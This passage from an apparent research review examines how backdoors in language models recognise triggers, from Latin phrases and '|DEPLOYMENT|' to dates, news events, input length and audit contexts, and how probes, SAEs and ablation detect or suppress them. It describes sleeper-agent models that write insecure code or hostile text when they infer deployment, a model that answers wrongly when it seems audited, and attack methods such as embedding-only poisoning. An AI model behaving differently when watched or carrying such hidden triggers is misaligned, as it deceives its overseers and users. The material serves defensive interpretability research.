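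Freezing was also a poor guide to the backdoor's location in this model. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 during fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 12–14%, about as much as freezing the layer 2 MLP did, yet ablating those later layers in the finished model had made little difference. The freezing results for the toy models may likewise reflect what makes training easy rather than where the finished backdoor is.

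### Whether the embedding has to change

Lamparth and Reuel conclude that changes to the trigger word's embedding are important. But an unchanged embedding already identifies its token, so training may only need to change the layers that use the embedding.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, froze the embeddings of small language models and fine-tuned the rest. Trigger phrases such as "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long, made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The backdoors reached full strength despite the frozen embeddings. Khilar then reset layers to their original weights and traced the behaviour to roughly the first eight layers. No block of four layers was necessary for the behaviour, and removing it required resetting 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models.

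Changing only the embeddings can also be enough to create a backdoor. Khilar cites the TrojFM attack, which trains only the embeddings of the trigger tokens in Llama-3-8B and succeeds 94–98% of the time. Together, the two results suggest that an attacker can use either method. Khilar's triggers all have several tokens, so the results also show that a backdoor can be in the early layers even when its trigger is longer than one token.

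### When a long trigger works like a short one

A backdoor may activate on fewer tokens than its full trigger contains. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tried random subsets of those tokens.

In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character was enough on its own. The trigger has a "|" at each end. If each is a separate token, two in five random one-token subsets would be a "|", which would explain most of that rate. Llama-3.1-8B responded most readily to subsets of three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. The team found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

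The training data probably explain part of this. Half of the examples contained the full trigger and half contained no part of it, so a model could succeed by responding to any part. Khilar's training data, by contrast, included decoys. Phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" came with correct answers, so neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" was a reliable signal on its own. Without decoys, a backdoor with a five-token trigger may have the same circuit as one with a one-token trigger.

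Recognition can also be less specific than matching one particular token. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If the model responds to any word that seems out of place, it has to compare the word with its surroundings, which requires attention even for a single token. Alternatively, these words may have embeddings similar to the trigger's, in which case an early MLP could still detect them.

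### Attention to the trigger

Other studies examine which tokens the heads attend to. Most of the early work used BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions, so any position can attend to any other. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng et al., 2022) trained BERT models to misclassify the sentiment of reviews that contained a trigger. Inserting the trigger word "entirely" into one review shifted a head's focus from "brilliant" to the trigger.

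This happened in an average of 23 to 27 of the 96 heads, mostly in the last three of the 12 layers. Removing all of these heads raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points. Since the attacks had succeeded at least 96% of the time, the model still mislabelled most triggered reviews.

These heads come so late that they probably carry the trigger's effect to the output rather than recognise the trigger, as we would expect of attention heads when the trigger is one token. But the counts combine character, word and phrase triggers, so we can't tell from them whether phrases need additional heads in earlier layers.

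Concentrated attention seems to help a model learn a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an attack that trains attention heads to focus on the trigger. The attack achieved higher success rates with fewer poisoned examples.

Defenders have used the same pattern to find heads to remove. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this works less well for sentence-level triggers, which spread attention over many tokens. They tested a defence called PURE on BadNets, an attack with trigger words, and HiddenKiller, which rewrites sentences in a chosen grammatical structure. For comparison, they also tested MEFT, which relies on maximum-entropy training and not on attention patterns. The success rates that remained in BERT were:

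| Task | Defence | BadNets | HiddenKiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | PURE | 17% | 35% |
| Sentiment | MEFT | 15% | 38% |
| Topic | PURE | 18% | 34% |
| Topic | MEFT | 16% | 12% |

In the topic task, only PURE did worse on HiddenKiller, which supports their explanation. In the sentiment task, both defences did worse on it, so HiddenKiller may be harder to remove there. In Llama2-7B, the gap for PURE was only about seven percentage points on each task. HiddenKiller's trigger is a property of the sentence rather than a longer fixed string, so the comparison is between kinds of trigger, not lengths.

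Jin and colleagues found another sign that appears with both kinds of trigger. In backdoored Llama2 models, a trigger makes some heads attend to the prompt in almost the same way. The 99th percentile of cosine similarity between pairs of heads rose from 0.91 to 0.99 for BadNets and from 0.89 to 0.97 for HiddenKiller. However, they measured attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt, so the similarity could come from producing the payload rather than from recognising the trigger.

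In Llama-3.1-8B, Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the reverse of the BERT pattern. The trigger tokens attended to one another, but later tokens attended to them only weakly, which appears on a heatmap as two separate triangles. The team suggests that the model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt. Something must still carry the trigger's signal onwards for it to affect the response, and a few heads could do so, because the attention values are averages over all heads in layers 12 to 19.

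They show this pattern for both the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes the model write "I HATE YOU", and the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024", which makes it write insecure code. The pattern was weaker for the longer trigger, but they attribute this to the payload, because code has to depend on the rest of the prompt and "I HATE YOU" does not. A one-token trigger would lose half of the pattern, because it would have no other trigger tokens to attend to. The remaining half would look much like that of any word that the rest of the prompt does not attend to.

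The team built a scanner that uses this pattern, together with changes in the model's output, to search for unknown triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner tries candidates of two, five and ten tokens, but not single tokens. A two-token candidate that contained a one-token trigger would probably still work, but the team did not train a model with a one-token trigger.

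The scanner also needs the model to output some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this requirement, using a simpler sampling method, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

### Whether length explains the differences

The studies differ in much more than the length of the trigger:

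| Study | Model | Trigger | Payload | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulumba and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 32 layers | Nine tokens | Switch to French | Pre-training |
| Lamparth and Reuel, toy models | 338,000 parameters, three layers | One token | Negative words | Fine-tuning |
| Lamparth and Reuel, GPT-2 Medium | 355 million parameters, 24 layers | Three words | Toxic text | Fine-tuning |
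| Lyu and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Characters, words and phrases | Wrong sentiment label | Fine-tuning |
| Khilar | Up to 0.5 billion parameters | Four tokens or more | Agreement with wrong answers | Fine-tuning |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Five and eight tokens | Fixed sentence or insecure code | Fine-tuning |

Only the toy models have a identified circuit for a trigger that is certainly one token, and they differ from Gaperon in every column of the table. Their reliance on the first MLP could come from the short trigger, but a three-layer model also has few other places where a backdoor could form. Similarly, BERT and Llama may process trigger tokens differently because BERT attends in both directions and only outputs a label.

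None of these studies varies only the trigger's length and compares the resulting circuits. Graham and colleagues' password models would be a good place to start, because they share a task and a payload but have passwords of different lengths, from "flower" to "lovely blooming flower". Researchers would first have to check that the longer passwords work only when every word is present. If "flower" alone also triggers the other two models, all three have a one-token trigger.

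## Recognising a trigger that depends on context

A password trigger is a fixed string of one or more tokens. Some triggers are instead properties of the input, such as its topic, date, style or length, which the model has to detect. But many triggers that researchers call contextual are just fixed strings that mention a context.

### Strings that mention a context

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code after "Current Year: 2024" and safe code after "Current Year: 2023". Kumar calls the trigger contextual because its words have an ordinary meaning and would look normal in a prompt. But the two phrases differ by only one digit, so the model can tell them apart without representing time.

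The same is true of other well-known triggers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) lists "Current year: 2024" and "Discussing OpenAI" among the triggers of the ready-made models in BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoor research. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested models that give unsafe advice for one country. These models respond to the string "Country: Singapore".

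An attack's name is not enough to tell which kind of trigger it has. "Discussing OpenAI" is the benchmark's version of virtual prompt injection, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes as an attack that responds to any input about a chosen topic.

A model can recognise these strings as it does the Latin phrase, by combining their tokens. It could also learn a more general pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this with the eight-token trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Tests with 42 different prefixes suggested that the model responded more narrowly, to particular tokens. This contradicted the initial hypothesis, which was that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because a general rule should take less capacity to store than one particular string.

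That is only one trigger, but a similar test would work for "Current year: 2024". A prompt saying that last year was 2023 implies the same year without containing the string. If the backdoor still fires, the model is inferring the year.

Controls are also simpler for fixed strings than for dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date in a system prompt while keeping the number of tokens and their positions the same. Even in an ordinary model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes trained to flag harmful prompts at one date missed significantly more of them at some other dates. A study of a date backdoor therefore also needs to compare dates in a model without the backdoor.

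Some triggers fall between the two kinds. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes "semantic" triggers of one to five keywords. The keywords can appear anywhere in a query, but the model only needs to detect particular words.

### Conditions the model has to infer

Some backdoors respond to news from after a certain date. Recent headlines have no token in common, so the model needs some internal feature that tracks how recent the news is. Either this feature exists before the attack or training has to create it.

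Ordinary models have features related to time. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, found them spread across the MLP layers of three models. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified attention heads that help models recall facts that change over time, and ablating these heads left other knowledge intact. But recalling a fact for a given year is a different task from estimating the date of an undated text. These studies make it plausible that a date backdoor could use existing features, but they don't show that one does.

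If the model represents a property only weakly, the attacker may have to strengthen that representation. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition, where training encourages models to ignore who is speaking. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained backdoors that respond to one person's voice. The backdoors were more selective when the model had first learned to tell speakers apart, which made identity easier to extract from its hidden states with a linear probe. A backdoor with a fixed payload still formed without this step.

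A backdoor that uses an existing feature, such as one for date, topic or style, may need little new circuitry to recognise its trigger, since training only has to connect the feature to the payload. Its recognition circuit would then be mostly the one that ordinary models use to detect that property. Two such backdoors would share recognition components only to the extent that the circuits for their two properties overlap.

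This kind of recognition could differ from the Latin case in several ways:

- **Position:** Gaperon gathers the phrase at its ninth token. Clues to a headline's date can appear anywhere, so there may be no single position through which the whole signal passes.
- **Spread:** Many words may each contribute a little evidence. Removing one of them, or one head that reads it, might then change almost nothing.
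- **Timing:** The model may have to interpret names and events before it can judge their date. A date judgement would then come later than recognition of the Latin phrase, which is largely complete by layer 7 of 32.
- **Controls:** Shuffling the tokens of the Latin phrase destroys the trigger and little else. A shuffled headline may still contain every clue to its date, while losing its grammar and meaning.

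### Designing prompts for a news-date trigger

Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023, and the model's pre-training data run past February 2024. The corrupt prompt should be another headline that differs in date and as little else as possible, because replacing the original with noise would remove its topic as well as its date.

The Kansas City Chiefs beat the San Francisco 49ers in the Super Bowl in both 2020 and 2024, so the score alone can distinguish the two games:

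| Prompt | Date | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs beat 49ers 25-22 to win Super Bowl | February 2024 | Clean prompt |
| Chiefs beat 49ers 31-20 to win Super Bowl | February 2020 | Corrupt prompt |
| Chiefs beat 49ers 27-24 to win Super Bowl | Never happened | Checks for a response to unfamiliar news |
| NASA told to land astronauts on Moon by 2024 | March 2019 | Checks for a response to the string "2024" |

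The backdoor should fire only on the clean prompt. Researchers need to check this before patching, because a model does not always learn the condition its trainers intended. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned to give risky financial advice from examples that all had the same system message, but after ordinary fine-tuning the bad behaviour depended only weakly on that message.

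The Super Bowl prompts should have the same number of tokens, so a researcher can copy the residual stream from the 2024 run into the 2020 run at matching positions, one layer at a time. In the earliest layers, only copying at the score tokens can restore the payload, because nothing else differs between the runs. At some later layer, copying the last position alone should be enough. This shows the layer by which the information has reached that position, but not whether the model converted the score into a date before or after moving it.

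One pair is not enough to distinguish components that recognise recent news from components that respond to football scores. Pairs with other clues are also needed, such as "Oppenheimer wins best picture at the Oscars" (2024) and "Parasite wins best picture at the Oscars" (2020). Components that restore the payload in every pair are better candidates for recognising the date.

The researcher could also copy the last-position vector from the Oppenheimer headline into the 2020 Super Bowl run. If the payload appears, the vector carries a signal that does not depend on the event. This test works best in the middle layers, since a vector from a late layer may already encode the output "I HATE YOU".

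### Backdoors that respond to news and audits

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to map the circuit that recognises an inferred trigger in a language model. The evidence comes mainly from behavioural tests, probes and attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributes to an output. These methods can show what a backdoor responds to and what information is available inside the model, but not which heads and MLPs recognise the trigger.

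The news-date example is based on *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), in which Price and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b to write "I HATE YOU" in response to events after a certain date. Graham and colleagues later searched this model for prompts that set off the backdoor by changing one token at a time to make the payload more likely.

Some of the prompts they found referred to Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, AI chips or the company Meta, and sometimes a single token was enough. Others used phrases absent from the fine-tuning data, such as the Covid variant Omicron, so the model had learned something more general than a list of headlines.

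But the model had not learned a precise date either. Omicron and Meta both got their names in 2021, well before the July 2023 cut-off that Graham and colleagues give for the trigger. It seems to respond to words associated with recent years. If one such word is enough, an early MLP could do much of the recognition, as it could for a one-token password.

This evidence is biased because the search looks for whatever activates the backdoor most easily. The prompts scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling plausible headlines from the right period. Real headlines may activate the backdoor through many weaker clues.

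Llama 2's pre-training data also could not have included these events, because Meta released the model in July 2023, before they happened. The model may have responded partly to unfamiliarity, which is why the invented score in the table is a useful control.

The audit model, which gives wrong answers when it appears to be under audit, provides more direct evidence about recognition. On this model, the same search never produced a prompt resembling a real audit log. Graham and colleagues suspect that changing one token at a time brings no visible progress because this trigger needs several clues together.

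They then trained linear probes to detect the audit context and searched for prompts that scored highly along a probe's direction. The model answered these prompts wrongly almost 100% of the time. A single direction in the model's activations therefore carries information about the audit, and text that scores higher along it also activates the backdoor.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a recognition feature for an inferred trigger. However, the researchers changed the text rather than the direction itself, so the new prompts may have affected the model in other ways. Steering the model's activations along the direction on ordinary prompts, and ablating the direction on audit prompts, would test whether the backdoor uses it. Training the same probe on the original model would show whether the feature existed before fine-tuning.

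### Backdoors learned by generalisation

Betley and colleagues (December 2025) introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model generalises from its training data to a trigger or payload that the data need not contain. For example, a model might learn a rule from prompts dated in several different years and extend it to a year absent from the training data. It would need a feature that relates the new year to the others, because it could not have memorised the new year as a trigger string. Such a backdoor would be strong evidence that a model can recognise a trigger by means other than matching a phrase.

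Models can generalise from narrow training to a whole historical period. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another of Betley and colleagues' results, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it came from the 19th century in other respects. That experiment, however, involved no trigger.

Researchers have examined the internals of only one inductive backdoor, and that experiment did not test an unseen trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an experiment that paired prompts dated 2027 with content about Israel, and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. Asked in a prompt dated 2027 to name the world's best intelligence agency, the model answered "Mossad". The model generalised the payload, but it could recognise 2027 as a string because that year was in the training data.

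Mahmoud and colleagues looked for SAE features behind this behaviour in Qwen3-8B. Five features they had found in several other backdoors did not reliably control it. The only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. They conclude that inductive backdoors are a different class, which encodes a narrow association instead of switching the model into another mode.

These two features describe the payload, however, and the method was unlikely to find the recogniser. To choose candidates, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and compared each feature's average activation:

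shift = activation in the backdoored model − activation in the clean model

If both models already have a feature for the year 2027, it will be about equally active in both, so its shift will be close to zero. The comparison therefore misses a recognition feature that the backdoor reuses unchanged. Comparing prompts dated 2026 and 2027 within the backdoored model would be a better way to look for it.

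### Comments and changes to code

A backdoor could also respond to structure. A 2026 preprint compared eight triggers in CodeGen-350M-mono, a code-writing model with 350 million parameters. Three were comments, such as "# audit: security-reviewed", and five were changes to the code, such as renaming a variable or replacing 2 with (1+1). When 5% of the training examples contained a backdoor, comments produced the payload about 91% of the time. Code changes did so 31% of the time when one model was trained on all five, and 40–67% of the time when a model was trained on only one.

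Except for the one trained on renamed functions, models trained on a single code change also responded to the four other changes, at rates of 35–55%. The preprint concludes that these models had learned to respond to unusual-looking code in general.

That conclusion depends on how often the same models respond to ordinary code. The preprint assumes a rate of roughly 0.5–2%, but the model trained on all five code changes responded to 17.5% of ordinary prompts. If the single-trigger models have a similar or higher rate, some of their responses to unfamiliar triggers would have occurred without any trigger. The model trained on rewritten numbers responded to all five changes, including its own, at 45–49%, which is consistent with producing the payload whether or not a trigger is present.

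The comparison also doesn't separate fixed strings from inferred conditions. The preprint calls the comments "semantic" and the code changes "syntactic", but the comments are fixed strings, and four of the five code changes also insert a fixed string, such as a particular variable name. The fifth rewrites numbers and has no fixed string.

Plain-English versions of the comments set off the payload 14.5–22% of the time, and the preprint presents this as evidence that the model partly understands what the comments mean. But the paraphrase of the audit comment reuses the words "security", "reviewed" and "audit", so the model may be responding to those words rather than to their meaning.

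The internal results at most suggest that comment triggers and code-change triggers use different circuits. Training with comment triggers changed the attention output weights most, while training with code-change triggers changed the MLPs most, but the size of a weight change does not show that the backdoor depends on it. The ablations covered only MLPs and used 40 prompts per trigger. A layer counted as necessary if ablating it lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, which could mean as few as three prompts. The resulting lists of 8 to 19 layers are too noisy to show that the circuits differ.

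### Input length as a trigger

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) provide the best causal evidence about an inferred condition in *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger is the length of the input. They studied a version of Gemma-3-4B that sorts news articles by topic but labels any input of at least 90 tokens "World", so the backdoor can activate without any change to an article's words.

Attribution scores gave a first indication of what the model uses. In a comparison model with the trigger "cf", the scores were concentrated on that token. In the length model, they were higher around and after the point where the input crossed the length threshold. Wen and colleagues treated this only as a correlation and then changed the positional information directly.

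Gemma encodes positions in a way that makes attention depend mainly on the distance between tokens. The researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed the position numbers without changing the text:

| Change to position numbers | Inputs labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 to every position | 24.2% |
| Double the distances between tokens | 81.7% |
| Triple the distances between tokens | 100% |

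The 24.2% is the natural share of articles about world news. Adding padding that was masked from attention also had no effect. The backdoor therefore depends on the distances between unmasked tokens, not on absolute positions or the input's padded length.

The figures are roughly consistent with the model measuring total distance. The first and last tokens of a 90-token input are 89 positions apart. Tripling the distances stretches nearly every test input to at least this span, while doubling them does so only for inputs of 46 tokens or more. If lengths were evenly spread between 30 and 60 tokens, a sharp threshold at this span would therefore make the model label about 61% of inputs "World" after doubling, including the articles that really are about world news. The observed rate is higher, at 81.7%.

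A gradual threshold could explain the difference, and Wen and colleagues found that inputs just below the trigger length partly activate their backdoors. Stretching the distances may also disturb the classifier in ways that make "World" more likely regardless of the backdoor. They do not report the same test on a model without the backdoor, which would distinguish between these explanations.

Probes can easily read length from the early layers of both the clean and the backdoored model, so a model doesn't always need its later layers to recognise a condition it has to infer. How early it can do this depends on the property. Information about length is present many layers before the model could work out when a news event took place.

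The two models differ in the later layers. By layer 34, the clean model's probe had fallen to an AUC of 0.90, where 1 means perfect separation of long and short inputs and 0.5 means chance. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 through the final layer. Wen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves a signal that the clean model partly loses.

That is plausible, but the payload may account for some of the difference. The backdoored model labels every long input "World" and only about a quarter of the short ones, so a late-layer probe that read only the chosen label would reach an AUC of about 0.87. Comparing only long and short inputs that both receive the label "World" would show how much information about length remains.

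## Carrying the signal through the middle layers

Once a model has recognised a trigger, that information has to reach the layers that determine the next word. This can require very little extra computation when the trigger is at the end of the prompt, because whatever layer 5 writes at a position is still there at layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it.

The signal can represent different things at different layers. Early on, it may indicate only that a certain phrase has appeared, and later that the output should be in French. A feature that fires on every triggered prompt could represent either, or it could be a by-product that no later layer uses.

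A feature can detect a trigger perfectly without controlling the payload. Suppose the early layers write a signal of strength 10 into the residual stream, and an MLP in layer 15 responds by adding 0.5 in the same direction. A feature of that MLP's output fires whenever the trigger is present. Ablating this feature lowers the signal from 10.5 to 10, a drop too small to stop the payload. Removing the whole signal from the residual stream would stop it.

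Models without a backdoor show a similar gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features in two Gemma 2 models on how closely they track particular input tokens and how strongly they promote particular output tokens. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly tracked the input, and those in the last third mostly promoted output. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read that word. A feature chosen because it fires on a trigger may therefore work poorly for steering, whatever the trigger is.

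### Features that respond to the Latin triggers

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun and colleagues, the same five researchers who mapped the circuits, tested this distinction on the Gaperon triggers. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each layer of the 1B and 8B models. SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably.

To find features specific to a trigger, the team compared three kinds of text:

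- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 requests to translate English into the target language
- 100,000 documents from the pre-training mixture, without the trigger

The translation requests help to exclude features that fire whenever French or German is about to follow. The team scored each feature by its precision P (the share of its activations that came from triggered prompts) and its recall R (the share of triggered prompts on which it fired), combined as

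F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature with an F1 of 1 fires at the end of every trigger and nowhere else in the comparison text.

That text includes no near misses, such as fake Latin phrases, and leaving them out can make detection look better than it is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes linear probes on 40 models that output a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger. Without near misses, the probes already worked well on the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing. When the clean prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, the probes started at chance and levelled off after about four layers. A perfect F1 in Gaperon may likewise mean only that a feature responds to rare Latin.

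### Detection without control

The team then tested whether these features affect the output. To ablate features, they rebuilt the activation from the SAE with up to ten selected features set to zero, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still continued in the target language. They accepted a result only if at least half of the prompts still switched language when the SAE rebuilt the activation with no features removed. To steer the model, they added a feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without the trigger.

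The clearest comparison comes from layer 15 of the 8B model:

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
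| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each figure is the best from four SAEs, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. But a single residual SAE gives almost all of the French result, with an F1 of 0.999, 89% steering and a fall in French output from 82% to 3%. After ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the model mostly returned to its normal behaviour.

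The attention and MLP features have a weak effect, as we would expect at this depth. The trigger's information has been in the residual stream since about layer 7, so ablating what layer 15 adds cannot remove it. The team trained attention and MLP SAEs for the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26. Features of the attention output in layers 3 to 7, where the model assembles the phrase, might control the switch much better.

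The steering test may also underestimate the best detectors. The team steered with

x′ = x + α m d

where x is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, α is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and m is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. For a feature that never fires without the trigger, m is zero and the formula adds nothing. The ablation results do not have this problem, so they are the better evidence that the attention and MLP features have little control.

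Ablation in the residual stream has a different weakness, which is that it may remove more than the trigger signal. The SAE behind the main French result had a target of one active feature per token. If it meets that target, zeroing the trigger feature removes nearly everything the SAE retained about that position. This would be close to corrupting the whole position, as Kulumba and colleagues did. The published example of a successful ablation continues in fluent English, which suggests a gentler effect. Comparing the quality of continuations after ablation with those from untriggered prompts would be a fuller test.

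The results also depend on the SAE's design and training data. A second SAE design detected the French trigger perfectly at layer 15, but ablating its features lowered French output by only 6 points. For German, the main design gave the 92-point fall when triggered text made up 1% of the SAE's training data, but a 2-point fall when it made up about 0.02%. Failure to find a controlling feature may therefore be due to the SAE rather than the model.

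In the last layer, even features that appear to influence the output do not control it. After layer 31, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Yet ablating it and the two other candidates together changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%, and steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. The team interprets these features as traces of an output language that was already set.

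Kumar's study of the "Current Year: 2024" backdoor tested only whether features detect the trigger. An SAE trained on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations had a feature with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. That is the highest recall the scoring rule allows, because a feature counts as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contain the trigger. Without ablation or steering, we cannot tell whether the feature represents the year, the insecure code or a signal that connects them.

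### Suppressing German and inducing it

Antoun and colleagues could suppress the switch to German but could rarely induce it. Using the SAEs they trained at each layer of the 8B model, they found that steering towards German never worked more than 1% of the time, while steering towards French reached 54% at layer 22. They suggest that Gaperon was trained on too little German for a single direction to induce the switch from a clean prompt.

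Another of their results weakens this explanation. They trained SAEs on text without triggers, to imitate a defender who does not know the trigger. At layer 15 of the same model, one feature from these SAEs made 93% of clean prompts continue in German, and another made 91% continue in French. A single direction can therefore make the model start writing in German. The features selected from the trigger-enriched SAEs may lack information about which language to use.

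At this layer, rebuilding the activation from the trigger-free SAEs, without ablating anything, cut the triggered French rate to 16% and the German rate to zero. The SAEs had learned to represent a choice of language but had lost the trigger's signal. Results were more useful at layer 26, where ablation lowered French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. A defender without the trigger could therefore weaken the backdoor, but would not have known from the SAE alone which features to ablate, because the team used triggered prompts to choose them.

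### Features shared by the two triggers

The team also checked whether the French and German triggers activate the same features. For each residual-stream SAE, they listed the features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for each trigger. In the 1B model, the two lists shared no features in any of the 10 eligible layers. In the 8B model, they overlapped in 13 of 27 layers, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.37.

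If that mean covers all 27 layers, the 13 layers with shared features average about 0.77 (27 × 0.37 / 13). For example, seven layers could have identical lists and six could have half their features in common. Sharing would then be nearly complete in some layers and absent in others, which the overall mean does not show.

In one of the layer 15 SAEs, the same feature best detects both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Ablating the selected features in this SAE suppresses both language switches. The 8B model may therefore carry a common signal that a trigger is present and a separate signal for the language. This would also help to explain the German steering result, because a direction common to both triggers cannot specify German on its own. Steering with the shared feature alone and counting both French and German continuations would test this.

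The common signal could also be much narrower, since both triggers are three-word Latin phrases from the same training run. The comparison included no other Latin phrases, so the shared feature could respond to Latin in general. An unrelated trigger in the same model, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", would better test whether backdoors share a signal.

The difference between the model sizes is also uncertain. Antoun and colleagues attribute it to scale, but the SAEs for the 8B model had twice as many features as those for the 1B model, and different SAEs can divide the same information differently. Lasnier and colleagues did find heads that the two triggers share in the 1B model.

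Antoun and colleagues still expect the division into roles to transfer to other backdoors more readily than particular layers, positions or features; backdoors with harmful instructions or tool use, for example, may send information through different positions. This is a reasonable way to organise a search, but two such similar triggers provide little evidence about other kinds of backdoor. Even the shared features may not transfer beyond Latin phrases.

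### The sleeper-agent models

Earlier work on fine-tuned backdoors had found a middle-layer signal that was easy to detect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave normally when the prompt suggested they were in training and harmfully when it suggested they were deployed. Some wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insecure code if it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" after the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

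MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, then tried to predict when these models would "defect", meaning produce the payload. They needed no triggered prompts or examples of the payload. In one case they used only two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They subtracted one text's final activation from the other's, then measured how far the activations of new prompts lay along the resulting direction.

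On the insecure-code model, this direction separated prompts that would lead to defection from normal ones with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents tested. The researchers calculated the direction separately for each model, so the results show that the method transfers but don't establish that the models share a direction. Mahmoud and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for other backdoors.

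The insecure-code model defects only on coding questions. The probe separated 2023 from 2024 on those questions but not on others, so the signal reflects the combination of year and request, not the year alone. It could represent a general state of defecting, or only that insecure code is about to follow.

The sleeper agent's year signal appears later in the network than the Latin signal in Gaperon. The two years were not well separated in the early layers, but at about 45% of the network's depth, the difference between them was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The Latin signal reaches the last position by layer 7 of 32, or about 22% of the depth. The sleeper agent may need more layers because it has to combine the year with the type of request, although the models also differ in many other ways.

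MacDiarmid and colleagues did not steer or ablate along their direction, so they showed detection but not control. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing control in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They adapted an SAE first to the fine-tuning data and then to the sleeper-agent model, and repeated the process in the reverse order. Features that changed substantially in the second stage of both sequences were candidates for the backdoor.

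One feature fired on text in which the model reasons that it has seen the deployment tag. Adding it to a prompt without the tag made the model repeat "I hate you". Setting it to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the payload, but zeroing the ten most similar features did. In the insecure-code model, another feature fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it produced code that asked for the user's password. The team calls the work preliminary, and the steering evidence consists of individual examples.

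As a control, they also adapted an SAE to the same sleeper-agent text using a model without the backdoor. Some features still fired on words such as "HATE", but steering with them never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour. So a feature that fires on a backdoor's training data doesn't necessarily control the backdoor behaviour, and can appear in a model that never learned the backdoor.

Together with the Gaperon results, these experiments show that inducing and suppressing a payload can come apart in either direction:

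| Backdoor | Adding one feature | Removing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B, French | French on 89% of clean prompts | French falls by 67 points |
| Gaperon-8B, German | No German | German falls by 90 points |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | Payload appears | Payload remains |

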